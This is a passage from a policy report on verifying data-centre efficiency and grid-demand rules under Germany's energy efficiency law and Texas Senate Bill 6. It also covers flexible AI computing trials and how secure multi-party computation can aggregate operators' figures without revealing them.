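*Aufbau eines Registers für Rechenzentren in Deutschland und Entwicklung eines Bewertungssystems* (Radgen, Schuckert and colleagues, 2025) summarises the Act's original limits. The proposed changes are in the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), a bill that the federal government sent to parliament in June. The trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026) compares the old and new size thresholds.

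| Duty | 2023 Act | June 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | From 300 kW of connected power | From 500 kW of installed IT power |
| PUE, sites opened before July 2026 | 1.5 from July 2027, 1.3 from July 2030 | 1.6 from July 2027, 1.4 from July 2030 |
| PUE, sites opened since July 2026 | 1.2, within two years of opening | 1.2, within four years of opening |
| Share of energy reused as heat, new sites | 10%, rising to 15% for sites opening from July 2027 and 20% from July 2028 | Same shares, within four years and with wider exemptions |
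| Renewable electricity | 50% since 2024, 100% from 2027 | 50% since 2024, 100% from 2030 |

As with the EU label, operators only have to balance renewable purchases against consumption on paper.

The cabinet approved the bill on 24 June 2026. Germany had missed the EU's October 2025 deadline for writing the Energy Efficiency Directive into national law, and the Commission had opened infringement proceedings. Oder (2026) reported in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* that experts disagreed about the looser rules before a parliamentary hearing in October. In December the economy committee voted for the bill, according to the Bundestag's *EU-Energieeffizienzrichtlinie wird umgesetzt* (2026). The 2023 limits apply until the new law takes effect. If it takes effect after 1 January, the 100% renewable duty will start first.

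The campaign group LobbyControl cites a forecast, commissioned by the economy ministry, that data centres would use about 2.5 TWh more in 2030 without the Act. That is 12% of the 21.3 TWh they needed in 2025, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Energieverbrauchseffektivität von 1,2* (2026). The forecast is a model of what the Act should achieve, so it isn't evidence that the limits work.

### What the register shows

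In August, Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Ein Armutszeugnis für die Bundesregierung* that the public should now be able to look up individual data centres' electricity and water use in the register for the first time. Julian Bothe of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, called the data grossly incomplete.

Radgen and colleagues designed the register's prototype, which publishes each site's name, company, postcode, town and opening date, along with its efficiency figures and available waste heat. It hides the street address, contact person, number of tenants and automatic ID number. Tenants file their own reports and name their building in confidence, so the agency can link the servers' efficiency to the building's without the landlord having to name its customers. The live register may differ from the prototype in some fields.

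The government's dataset contained 463 data centres when it wrote the bill, up from the 335 German reports in the EU's first round. The industry counts about 1,200 data centres in Germany, which would mean 39% had reported. As in the EU count, some of the 1,200 may be too small to be required to report.

The bill would end most public access to site data. The agency could pass site data to researchers, but any other release would have to be "aggregated and anonymised" unless the operator agreed. Operators could also leave trade secrets out of what they publish themselves. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, welcomed the stronger protection in April and wanted the national reporting platform abolished. The bill would also require tenants to help the building operator complete its report, which should improve the data.

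The bill's savings figure shows why outsiders might want more than a national average. The government estimates that the looser PUE limits will save operators €2.9 billion by 2030. It based the estimate on 195 sites with a combined IT capacity of about 1,281 MW and an assumed cost of €2,300 per kilowatt for new cooling. It says the sites that benefit are existing ones with a PUE above 1.4.

The calculation seems to count the wrong sites. A site with a PUE of 1.5 would still have to improve its cooling to reach 1.4, so it saves only the extra cost of going down to 1.3. Sites between 1.3 and 1.4 avoid an upgrade altogether, but the calculation leaves them out. Anyone could redo it if the register published the number of sites and their IT capacity in each PUE band, which would not require naming the sites.

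### Enforcing a limit on one site

The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) enforces the data centre rules and includes the agency that runs the register, so an official can compare a named site's reported PUE with its limit. The bill would also require BAFA to spot-check whether operators report properly, and allow it to demand evidence within four weeks. The clause on spot checks covers reporting and energy management but doesn't mention the PUE limits, so an operator that reports a false but plausible PUE might never have to show its meter readings.

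A site that exceeds its PUE limit would risk a fine of up to €100,000, while new cooling for a site with 1 MW of IT capacity costs €2.3 million at the government's price of €2,300 per kilowatt. German law allows authorities to exceed the maximum fine to take away what an offender gained, but they would have to prove the gain. The fine for failing to report would be at most €50,000, so an operator with a very poor PUE might prefer not to report.

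### Comparing regulated and unregulated sites

Showing that the limits improved efficiency is harder than identifying a site that exceeds them. The average German PUE was 1.57 in 2021, according to the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute. Mittelstand Cafe, citing Bitkom and the Borderstep Institute, gives 1.43 for 2025. If the two figures are comparable, PUE fell by 0.14 in four years before any limit applied. At that rate it would reach about 1.25 in 2030 even without the limits, and a minister could wrongly credit the Act with the whole improvement.

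Difference-in-differences is a method for removing such a trend. The analyst measures the change in a group that a rule covers, then subtracts the change over the same period in a similar group that it doesn't cover. With invented figures:

| Group | PUE before | PUE after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated sites | 1.60 | 1.45 | −0.15 |
| Comparable unregulated sites | 1.50 | 1.44 | −0.06 |

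estimated effect = −0.15 − (−0.06) = −0.09

The limit therefore lowered PUE by an estimated 0.09, which saves 0.9 GWh a year at a site whose IT equipment uses 10 GWh a year. Looking only at the regulated sites would have given an estimate of 0.15, which is two thirds too high.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can observe this directly, and there is some reason to doubt it here. The regulated sites started with a higher PUE, so they had more old cooling plant to replace and more room to improve. If their PUE would have fallen by 0.10 anyway, the limit lowered it by only a further 0.05.

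Analysts usually test the assumption by checking whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. This will be difficult in Germany because operators first had to report in May 2024, on their 2023 figures, and parliament passed the Act in November 2023. Every later report comes from operators that already knew which limit they would face, and some will have upgraded early. If analysts treat 2024 to 2026 as the period before the limit, any early upgrades will make the limit's effect look too small.

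Finding an unregulated group is also difficult. The bill would accidentally create a good one, since sites between roughly 300 and 500 kW would no longer have to meet any PUE limit. A 480 kW site is much like a 520 kW site, so comparing sites just below and just above 500 kW would be a fair test. But the same change in the definition would also exempt the smaller sites from reporting, and their PUE would disappear from the register. Parliament could require them to report for a few more years without making them meet the limits.

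Data centres in other EU countries could also serve as a comparison group, because they report the same figures to the European database. An analyst would need records for individual sites from the Commission, with the German sites marked. The comparison may not last, because the planned EU minimum standards would cover those countries too.

Operators report by calendar year and the first efficiency limit starts in mid-2027, so 2028 will be the first full year under it. Reports for that year will arrive in spring 2029.

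### Following the same sites

Each group in such a comparison has to contain the same sites before and after. Suppose a region has two data centres, A and B, each with 10 GWh of IT energy and a PUE of 1.6. A third, C, then opens with 20 GWh and a PUE of 1.2.

| Site | IT energy (GWh) | PUE in year 1 | PUE in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| B | 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 20 | not open | 1.2 |
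| Average, weighted by IT energy | | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The average falls by 0.2 although neither old site has improved. If the region's limit for existing sites were 1.5, the average would make both old sites appear to meet it when neither does.

Sites that leave the register have a similar effect. Suppose it holds 200 data centres above 500 kW with an average PUE of 1.45, and 250 smaller ones with an average of 1.63. The simple average is 1.55. If the new threshold removes the smaller sites, the average immediately drops to 1.45. Weighting the average by energy use would make the drop smaller, because small sites use little energy, but would not prevent it.

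With stable pseudonyms, an analyst can see that A and B appear in both years, compare only those two, and find no change. The analyst can also report C separately, because a limit for new buildings might have affected its design.

The register could easily provide such codes. The prototype already gives each site a hidden ID number, which an anonymised release would show in place of the site's name. The agency should assign the released codes at random and keep the list that matches them to sites. If it calculated them from the sites' names with a known formula, anyone could run 1,200 names through that formula and work out which code belongs to which site. Each code also has to stay with its building after a sale, or the analyst will record the sale as one closure and one opening.

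Replacing a site's name with a code doesn't make it anonymous if the other columns identify it. Many postcodes have only one data centre, so publishing the postcode is nearly the same as publishing the name. Even with broader categories, many sites could be singled out. If the 463 sites were spread evenly over Germany's ten postcode regions, each region would have about 46. Combining the bill's seven size classes with five age bands would give 35 possible combinations for those 46 sites, and many sites would be the only one in their combination.

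Outside sources make it easier to match coded sites in the register to named ones. One such source is the public waste heat platform that German law provides for. Under the bill, data centres above 1 MW would have to submit their name, address and yearly amount of heat to the platform, and the agency would publish this unless it was a trade secret or a security risk. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so if the platform lists 40 GWh of heat for a named site and the register has one coded site in that region with total energy of about 40 GWh, the two are probably the same site.

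If a site keeps the same code every year, anyone who identifies it in one year can find its figures for all the others. A new code each year would limit this, but then nobody could track A and B from year to year. For a public table, the agency could remove the postcode, merge size classes and round the energy figures. Researchers who need those details could use the full table under a confidentiality agreement, which the bill's research clause seems to allow.

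### What happened when buildings had to report

No site has had to meet the German limits yet, so nobody can have evaluated them. The closest evidence comes from American cities whose laws require owners of large buildings to report their energy use, which the city then publishes. Most of these laws set no limit, so they show what disclosure achieves by itself.

In *Benchmarking and Energy Savings* (2012), the US Environmental Protection Agency followed about 35,000 buildings whose owners entered their energy data in its software every year from 2008 to 2011. Average consumption fell by 7%. Because the agency tracked the same buildings throughout, new buildings joining the sample can't explain the drop. But the study had no comparison group, and the period included a deep recession, which emptied some offices. Owners who keep entering data for four years are probably also more interested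 in saving energy than most owners.

In the working paper *Does Information Provision Shrink the Energy Efficiency Gap?* (Resources for the Future, 2015), Palmer and Walls used difference-in-differences to estimate that disclosure laws in Austin, New York, San Francisco and Seattle had reduced utility spending by about 3% in the office buildings they covered. They thought this was mainly because owners had become more attentive to energy.

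Disclosure may well affect data centres less than offices. Electricity is one of a data centre operator's largest costs, so the operator can't overlook the bill as an office landlord can. A legal limit might do more than disclosure, because it forces the least efficient sites to improve.

Even a 3% cut in electricity use would be hard to detect in the German data. With constant IT energy, it would lower a PUE of 1.43 by about 0.04, roughly as much as the national average has been falling each year. In the EU's first reporting round, about one site in seven had a missing or implausible PUE. An evaluator would need several years of clean, linked reports to separate such an effect from the trend and the errors.

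### Ways to meet the limit on paper

A site can also lower its PUE without saving energy. The electricity used by fans inside servers counts as IT energy. If the operator lets the room get warmer, the cooling plant uses less power but the fans spin faster. Suppose a site uses 10 GWh for IT and 2.4 GWh for overhead, a PUE of 1.24. In a warmer room, IT energy rises to 10.5 GWh and overhead falls to 2.1 GWh. The PUE falls to 1.20, which meets the limit for new sites, but total consumption rises from 12.4 to 12.6 GWh. Regulators can detect this from the register if it contains both energy figures for both years and a code that links the site's entries from one year to the next.

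The bill would also exclude from PUE any equipment used exclusively to raise the temperature of waste heat, such as a heat pump that feeds a district heating network. This is reasonable, since counting that equipment would discourage operators from supplying heat. But a heat pump also cools the water that returns to the data centre, which does part of the chillers' job, so an operator could use the exemption to leave some cooling energy out of its PUE. If a site uses 10 GWh for IT, 2 GWh for ordinary overhead and 0.6 GWh for heat pumps, its PUE is 1.26 with the pumps and 1.20 without. An inspector would have to visit the site, or at least see its plant diagram, to decide whether the pumps serve only the heat network.

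The ministry's April draft would have gone further by letting the operator of a new site use a planned PUE, calculated for servers running at 80% load, instead of a measured one. Gröger (2026) discussed the draft for the Öko-Institut in *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie*, and AlgorithmWatch (2026) objected to replacing measured values with planned ones.

Suppose a site has room for 10 MW of servers, with a fixed overhead of 0.8 MW plus a tenth of the IT load. At 8 MW its PUE is 1.20, but in its early years it might run at 3 MW, with a PUE of 1.37. A rule based on planned values would count the site as compliant even if it never filled up, and a register of those values couldn't show whether sites meet the limit in practice. The June bill dropped planned values for PUE and gave new sites four years to reach 1.2 in operation, which allows them time to fill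 up but still requires measured PUE to meet the limit.

The limit also depends on the opening date. A data centre that started on 30 June 2026 faces a limit of 1.5 next year, or 1.6 under the bill, while one that started a day later has to reach 1.2. An operator with an almost finished building therefore had good reason to switch on a few racks in June and declare the site open. A count of openings by month would show whether many did so, without naming operators. To challenge a particular operator, BAFA would have to check how much electricity the site's servers used that summer.

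### Heat that nobody takes

Waste heat is harder to regulate than PUE because it needs a buyer. Kolb (2026) reports in *Rechenzentren boomen*, written for the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV, that most of the heat from German data centres goes unused. Bitkom (2026) says operators would sell it at cost but can't find buyers.

The bill exempts a new data centre from the reuse share if a nearby heat network has not accepted an offer of heat at production cost within six months, or if a cost-benefit analysis shows no reasonable way to connect. A site is also exempt if it has an agreement with a town that intends to build a network and could then meet its share within ten years. A site that has a connection may fall short of its share. For example, a data centre that uses 50 GWh a year would normally have to reuse 5 GWh at the 10% rate, but with a connection it could deliver 0.5 GWh and still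 comply.

The exemptions could be expensive. Jendrischik (2026), in *Abwärme Rechenzentren*, cites an estimate by the research institute Fraunhofer ISI that 80 TWh of heat worth €5.8 billion will go to waste by 2045. The amount the original rule would have saved depends on how many networks would have taken the heat, which the register can't show. If a site reports zero reuse, its operator may have made a serious offer that the network refused, or an offer designed to fail, or none at all.

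An operator can easily design an offer that a utility will refuse. A heat network that runs at 80°C can't use water at 30°C without a heat pump, and the production cost may include the pump, the pipe and the electricity. The operator can quote a price that no municipal utility would pay, wait six months and claim the exemption. A utility can also have honest reasons to refuse, such as a long contract with a waste incinerator.

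To tell these cases apart, BAFA would need the date of each offer, the amount and temperature of the heat, the price, and the network's reply. It would also need the names of both companies, so that it could check the operator's account with the network. The bill helps a little, because a network that receives an offer must tell the data centre how much capacity it has, which should leave a written record.

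Evaluating the rule takes less information. The agency could publish how many new sites made offers, how many networks accepted, the typical price and temperature of accepted and refused offers, and how much heat was eventually delivered. If most refused offers cost far more than the accepted ones, the exemption is probably too easy to get. The agency would have to publish only national figures, because a town usually has only one heat network and readers could tell from local figures who had refused whom.

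## Texas: checking that data centres cut demand when asked

During a freeze in February 2021, millions of Texan households lost electricity while nearby industrial sites kept running, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, lets the grid operator make large customers cut their demand in an emergency. A grid can run short of power in a single evening, so to check that a data centre complied, the authorities have to know how much power it drew from the grid in particular hours.

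### What Senate Bill 6 requires

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* sets standards for new or larger grid connections at sites whose total load would exceed 75 MW. The state regulator, the Public Utility Commission, may lower that threshold. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, decides when to use the emergency powers.

Before connecting, a customer must tell its utility whether it is seeking a similar connection elsewhere in Texas that might lead it to change, delay or drop this one. The customer may withhold or anonymise commercially sensitive details. Duplicate requests are a serious problem for planners because ERCOT's connection queue had reached 474 GW by August 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Suppose a developer plans to build only one 300 MW site but sets up two project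 companies, and each asks a different utility for a 300 MW connection. If both companies leave out the name and place of the other request, ERCOT can't match the requests and may plan for 600 MW. If both forms carried the same random code, ERCOT could count one project without learning who was behind it.

The customer must also report any backup generators that can't export to the grid and can supply at least half the site's demand. The utility passes this information to ERCOT. Customer-specific information that ERCOT obtains from utilities for transmission planning is exempt from the state's public records law, so the reporting is confidential rather than anonymised.

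The Act provides three ways to reduce demand:

| Measure | Who it applies to | When ERCOT can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup order: start the generators or cut load | Sites under the connection standards that have such backup generators | After using all available market services, except those that steady the grid's frequency |
| Forced cut | Most customers connected at transmission voltage after 2025 | When utilities must disconnect customers to protect the grid |
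| Paid cut | Volunteers with at least 75 MW of demand | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice |

Customers that already use less when the wholesale price rises can't join the paid scheme. Prices usually rise sharply in an emergency, so ERCOT would be paying these customers for cuts they would have made anyway. To apply the exclusion, ERCOT has to compare a named site's load with the price hour by hour.

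The commission published draft connection standards in March 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. DiGangi reports that it adopted a softer version on 18 September, which dropped the draft's non-refundable connection fee and gave sites more time to start drawing power. The paid scheme was less advanced. Slides by the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) show that its staff were still asking in October 2025 which details the commission should settle and which to leave to ERCOT. It is unclear whether ERCOT has bought any cuts since.

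In July 2026, Texas let an AI data centre connect beside a wind farm on the condition that it could cut its load rapidly in grid emergencies, according to *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026). Utility Dive reports that ERCOT's new connection process also has a path for customers that let ERCOT curtail their demand when the local network is overloaded.

By late July, both bodies wanted more authority over data centres (Weber, 2026, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*). In August, the governor paused new data centre connections for an audit of the queue, which ERCOT aimed to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). It is unclear whether the pause has ended.

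ERCOT doesn't appear to have ordered any data centre to cut demand under the Act. Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT*, reports that the grid met record demand in July 2026 with help from solar power and batteries. The evidence on whether data centres can make such cuts therefore comes from trials.

### Why a yearly total can't show a cut

A site that draws 200 MW on average uses 1,752 GWh a year. If it cuts 50 MW for three hours, it saves 0.15 GWh, less than a hundredth of 1% of the total. If it does the postponed work that night, the total may not change. Yearly reports, such as those planned for the US energy survey, therefore could not show whether the site had cut demand when asked.

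Interval data show the drop directly. With a reading every 15 minutes, a three-hour event covers twelve readings, and later readings show whether the site drew more than usual to make up for lost time. Even these readings are too coarse to check a very fast response. A site that falls from 200 MW to 150 MW after five minutes averages 167 MW over the quarter-hour, and so does one that waits ten minutes and then falls to 100 MW. A rule that requires a response within a minute needs readings every few seconds, at least around the start of the event.

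### Measuring a cut against similar days

Power readings alone are enough to check some duties. If ERCOT orders a site to stay below 150 MW, an inspector only has to compare the readings with that limit. But if ERCOT pays for a reduction, or wants to know how much a scheme cut demand, it has to estimate how much power the site would have drawn otherwise. Grid companies call this estimate the baseline.

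A common method is to take perhaps ten recent days without an event, using weekdays for a weekday, and average the site's load during the same hours. The analyst then adjusts the result for conditions on the day:

baseline = average load in the event hours on similar days × (load just before the event ÷ average load at that time on similar days)

credited cut = baseline − metered load

Suppose a site averaged 190 MW on similar days, both during the event hours and just before them. Just before the event, it was drawing 200 MW, so its baseline is 200 MW. The meter reads 150 MW during the event, so ERCOT credits the site with a cut of 50 MW.

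This works fairly well for an office block, whose demand follows the weather and working hours. The load of an AI data centre depends much more on which jobs are running, and the past ten days may be a poor guide to that. Suppose a training job that used 40 MW ended just as the event began. The site would have drawn 160 MW without any request, so the true cut is 10 MW and the other 40 MW of the credit is for a drop that would have happened anyway.

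The error can also go the other way. If the operator held back a 30 MW job that was about to start, the site would have drawn 230 MW and the true cut is 80 MW. Such errors would roughly cancel out over many events if the timing of jobs were unrelated to the timing of events. But an operator that sells cuts knows its own schedule and can offer the most on days when a big job is due to end. With 24 hours' notice, it could also run unnecessary work just before the event to raise its baseline. ERCOT could prevent this by basing the adjustment on the load before it gave notice, though a data centre's load can change a lot in a day.

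To decide between the 50 MW and 10 MW figures, an auditor would need the log from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. The log would show when the 40 MW job ended, whether it finished or the operator stopped it, and which jobs the operator slowed or paused during the event. Readings from the racks would show how far the power used by those jobs fell.

The auditor would also need the list of waiting jobs. If another 40 MW job was ready to run on the free machines and the operator held it back because of the event, the site would otherwise have drawn 200 MW, so the full 50 MW would be a real cut.

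A code for each job, its start and stop times, its power use and its place in the queue would be enough for the auditor, who does not have to know what the job computed or for whom. Large operators probably have most of this data already. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) presents detailed power measurements from a 150 MW Meta data centre with 83,000 GPUs and describes how the company adjusts power as the workload changes.

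If ERCOT only wants to know how well a scheme works overall, it can choose test days at random instead of using job logs. Jobs would end just as often on test days as on other days, so with enough tests the difference in average load would show the effect of the request. ERCOT could measure this from the sites' combined load, without identifying any site.

### Trials of flexible AI computing

Emerald AI, a company that sells software for adjusting data centres' power use, has run several trials with partners. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes one from May 2025 on 256 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. On two days of high demand, the software held the cluster's power 25% below its average base load for three hours.

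The software could save power by limiting how much each GPU drew, giving a job fewer GPUs, or pausing the job. Pausing suits training particularly well because training systems save their progress at checkpoints and can resume from there, as *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) explains.

The team labelled each job with the loss of speed its user would accept over three to six hours: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. Every job stayed within its allowance, in the two grid events and across all 33 experiments. The cuts could still have slowed some jobs substantially, since a job with a 50% allowance could lose half its speed and still count as a success.

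The result also depends on the mix of jobs. In one of the four mixes, 14 of the 32 machines answered user requests that the software was not allowed to slow. If all machines used the same power, a 25% cut in the total would require a 44% cut across the other 18. A data centre that mostly answers users in real time could reduce its demand by much less, unless it sent their requests to another region.

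A later trial ran in London in December 2025. Its partners, Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, published the results in March 2026 in *Power-Flexible AI Factories*. EPRI is a research institute for the power industry, National Grid runs the high-voltage network in England and Wales, and Nebius owns the data centre.

| | Phoenix | London |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 256 GPUs | 96 newer GPUs, 130 kW |
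| Deepest cut | 25% | 40% |
| Longest cut | 3 hours | Over 10 hours, at 10% |
| Speed | 15 minutes to ramp down | 30% within 40 seconds |
| Readings | GPUs' own sensors | GPUs' sensors, checked against rack meters |

The London test was harder in one respect. National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests over five days, some without warning, and Emerald AI did not know when jobs would start or stop. The cluster met every target, and during the ten-hour cut the most important jobs ran at 98.8% of normal speed. But the jobs were all fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), which is easier to slow than a service that people are waiting for.

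Most of the people who ran these trials had an interest in the outcome. Ten of the fifteen people who wrote up the Phoenix trial worked for Emerald AI, one for the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the others for EPRI and a local utility. Emerald AI raised $150 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1.05 billion (Dina, *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down*, 2026). National Grid, one of the two bodies that set the London test, stood to gain if Emerald AI passed, because its investment arm has a stake in the company (New Energy World, *AI enables data centre demand flexibility in UK-first trial*, 2026). NVIDIA can sell more chips if flexible data centres get grid connections sooner.

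The results may well be right, but a perfect record on 22 requests isn't strong evidence of near-perfect reliability. Software that failed on one request in eight would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 22 without a failure. The 200 or so individual power targets add less evidence than that many independent tests would, because many belonged to the same events.

The 75 MW at which the Texas standards apply is also far above 130 kW. Neither trial measured a whole building, where cooling affects the percentage cut. Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT load and an overhead of 10 MW plus a tenth of the IT load, so it draws 120 MW. If the operator cuts IT load by 25%, the site's draw falls to 92.5 MW. That is a cut of 23%, and perhaps less at first if the cooling plant takes time to slow down.

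NVIDIA lists other trials in Chicago, Virginia and Portland. Aurora, a data centre of nearly 100 MW in Virginia, should provide a much larger test. Emerald AI and its partners planned it for 2026, but it is unclear whether it has opened.

### Less computing, or a diesel engine

A data centre can also reduce its grid demand without slowing any jobs. In September 2026, Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA founded an alliance to promote flexible data centres. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, counts shifted computing, stored energy and paired generation as forms of flexibility. The Texas backup order likewise lets a site either use its generators or cut its load.

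In an emergency, the grid operator can treat using less power and switching to diesel generators as equal, because a 50 MW drop at the meter helps the grid equally either way. The difference matters a great deal to the neighbours and the climate, because replacing 50 MW of grid power for three hours would burn about 40,000 litres of diesel, at a typical 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. The Act doesn't allow a site to break emissions limits to obey an order, so an environmental inspector may need to know how long the generators ran.

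As in Ireland, the grid meter can't show that, because it misses power generated on site. Interval readings from the generators and batteries would show how much of the drop came from them. Readings of IT power would show whether computing had fallen or the operator had only turned down the cooling for a while. Batteries also have to recharge, so part of the cut may return as extra demand a few hours later.

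The Act's disclosure rule doesn't cover some backup generators. A 200 MW site with 90 MW of backup can't supply half its own demand, so this rule doesn't require it to report its generators. The site could still use them to deliver a paid 50 MW cut in grid demand, and ERCOT might believe it had paid for a reduction in computing.

A data centre that shares a grid connection with a power plant needs another meter, because imports can fall without the data centre cutting its load. Suppose a site uses 200 MW, taking 120 MW from a wind farm and importing the other 80 MW. If imports fall to 30 MW, either the data centre has cut its load by 50 MW or the wind farm is supplying 50 MW more.

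### What interval data reveal, and what could replace them

The power readings used to verify that a data centre cut demand also reveal a lot about its business. Load jumps when a big training run starts, stays high, and drops when the run ends or crashes. The size of the jump shows roughly how many chips the run uses. The London cluster drew about 1.4 kW per GPU, and the Meta site has about 1.8 kW of capacity per GPU, so a jump of 100 MW suggests a run on roughly 55,000 to 74,000 GPUs. A competitor could use this to estimate how large a new model is likely to be and when it might be released.

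Load curves also show how full a site is, which would help a customer bargain over the price of spare capacity. One company's jobs are harder to pick out in a colocation building with many tenants, but more detailed data make it easier. In London, Emerald AI's software used readings for each job to learn the "power signatures" of different kinds of job, meaning how each kind responded to a power limit or a pause. An outsider with only the grid meter's readings couldn't do this nearly as well. An auditor would want the same job-level readings to correct a baseline.

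The utility usually has the interval readings already, so ERCOT could check compliance without seeing them. After each event, the utility could issue a digitally signed statement that a named site had or had not stayed below its limit. The signature would prove that nobody had altered the statement. If the operator didn't want to share the readings with the utility either, a cryptographic proof that keeps them hidden might replace the signed statement.

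A yes or no answer reveals very little about the site's business, although repeated answers at different limits would gradually narrow down its load. It also doesn't distinguish a site that missed its limit by 1 MW from one that ignored the order, so the statement should give the size of any shortfall. It could also state whether generators had run. But if the question is whether the site delivered a 50 MW cut, the answer depends on the accuracy of the baseline, and a site whose load fell only because a training job happened to end would get a signed yes.

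The public could see the combined response of all sites. Like an average PUE, this total can hide a site that failed to comply, so regulators can't use it to penalise anyone.

When evaluating the policy, the total cut across sites can be more accurate than the figure for any single site. Suppose ERCOT asks ten sites for 50 MW each. If each baseline is typically wrong by 40 MW and the errors are independent, the error in the total is about 40 × √10, or 126 MW. This is about 25% of the 500 MW requested, compared with 80% for one site. The errors won't cancel if most operators offer cuts when their jobs are about to end, and a total for only two or three sites would expose each operator's figures to the others. ERCOT could publish totals only when enough sites took part, use signed answers to enforce limits, and ask for job logs when it doubted a cut it was paying for.

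## Adding up operators' figures without seeing them

In every scheme described so far, a ministry, a statistics office or a grid company sees each site's figures. Secure multi-party computation is a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a joint result without seeing each other's inputs. Operators could use it to produce a national total even if they trusted nobody with their own figures.

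### Splitting a figure into random shares

The simplest version is additive secret sharing. Suppose three operators draw 30, 50 and 20 MW and want to publish only the total. They agree to calculate modulo 1000, keeping only the last three digits of any sum. Each operator picks two random numbers as shares, then chooses a third share so that all three add up to its real figure. The first operator's shares might add up to 2,030, which becomes 30.

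| | Real figure (MW) | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 | Share for server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 30 | 412 | 877 | 741 |
| Operator B | 50 | 105 | 660 | 285 |
| Operator C | 20 | 903 | 51 | 66 |
| Sum, last three digits | 100 | 420 | 588 | 92 |

Three organisations each run one server. Every operator sends one share to each server, and each server adds up the shares it receives and publishes the sum. The published sums of 420, 588 and 92 add up to 1,100, which is 100 modulo 1,000, so the total is 100 MW.

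Server 1 can't infer anything about A's real figure from 412, because A was equally likely to send that number whatever its figure was. If servers 1 and 2 combine their shares, they have 412 and 877, but the missing share could be anything from 0 to 999, and so could A's figure. All three servers would have to combine their shares to work out that A draws 30 MW. Each operator therefore needs to trust only one server to keep its share private. An industry association, a university and a ministry might be suitable organisations to run one server each.

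Operators can collude too, and the servers can't prevent it. If B and C tell each other their figures, they can subtract their combined 70 MW from the published total of 100 MW to get A's 30 MW. The method hides each operator's figure during the addition, but the total can still reveal it, so a scheme would still need a threshold or dominance rule. A dominance rule is awkward to apply here because nobody can see which contributor is the largest. The servers would have to test for dominance using the shares, which takes a more complicated protocol than addition.

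If an operator lies, nobody notices. B could split 40 instead of 50, and the total would come to 90. B could also enter 350, see a published total of 400, and subtract the extra 300 to get the true total, while everyone else had a false one. A dishonest server could also falsify the total by publishing 430 instead of 420.

Honest mistakes are just as hard to find. If B enters its figure in kilowatts, as 50,000, the sum keeps only the last three digits, which are zeros, and the total drops to a believable 50 MW. Real systems use a much larger modulus, so the total would be 50,050, which is obviously wrong. But the servers still couldn't identify which operator had used the wrong unit.

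### How employers in Boston pooled their payrolls

Employers in Boston have used secure multi-party computation since 2015 to measure the pay gap between men and women. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor and local employers, wanted payroll data because census figures rely on what people remember earning. More than 100 employers supported the project, but it stalled over confidentiality. Bestavros, Lapets and Varia (2017) recall in *User-Centric Distributed Solutions for Privacy-Preserving Analytics* that no single organisation would accept liability for a leak, not even a large local university originally enlisted to do the study. The three were among the Boston University computer scientists who designed the multi-party computation used instead.

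Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, describe how it works. The system splits each number into two parts instead of three:

1. The council creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which only the council can use to decrypt it.
2. An employer opens a web page and enters its total pay by gender and job category in a table. The browser adds a large random number, called a mask, to each entry.
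3. The browser sends the masked entries to the university's server, along with the masks, which it has encrypted with the council's public key.
4. The server adds up the masked entries from all employers.
5. The council downloads that sum and the encrypted masks, decrypts the masks, adds them up and subtracts them from the sum.

If an employer pays its female managers $2 million and the mask is 731 million, the server stores their sum, 733 million, and can't separate the two. The council can read the mask but doesn't receive the sum. The server releases a result only if at least five employers have contributed.

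The university and the council could recover every employer's figures if they worked together. The designers assumed that both would follow the protocol, since cheating would ruin their reputations and expose them to lawsuits. They also acknowledged that whoever supplies the software could alter it to leak data, because an employer's browser runs whatever code the web page delivers. The first version also encrypted the masks with 1,024-bit keys, shorter than US standards then allowed for government use. Anyone who kept a copy of the server's contents and later broke the key could read everything.

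About 40 employers took part in 2015 and about 70 in 2016. The computing was easy, but the designers spent nearly two years explaining the method to executives and lawyers. They then had to deal with incompatible browsers, scheduling problems and typing errors. Nobody could look for suspicious entries after an employer submitted its data, so the web page flagged them beforehand. An employer that noticed a mistake could submit again. Some employers insisted on a non-disclosure agreement covering the masked data, even though masked data reveals nothing. Lapets and colleagues thought an enforceable agreement not to collude would protect employers better.

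Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024) found in *PETs in Practice*, a case study for the Open Data Institute, that the system costs little to run once it exists. A session usually lasts two weeks, and the council has to settle all its questions beforehand so that the university can write the code. That requirement would handicap regulators, who often learn what to ask only after seeing something odd in the data.

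### A pay gap measured on a changing group

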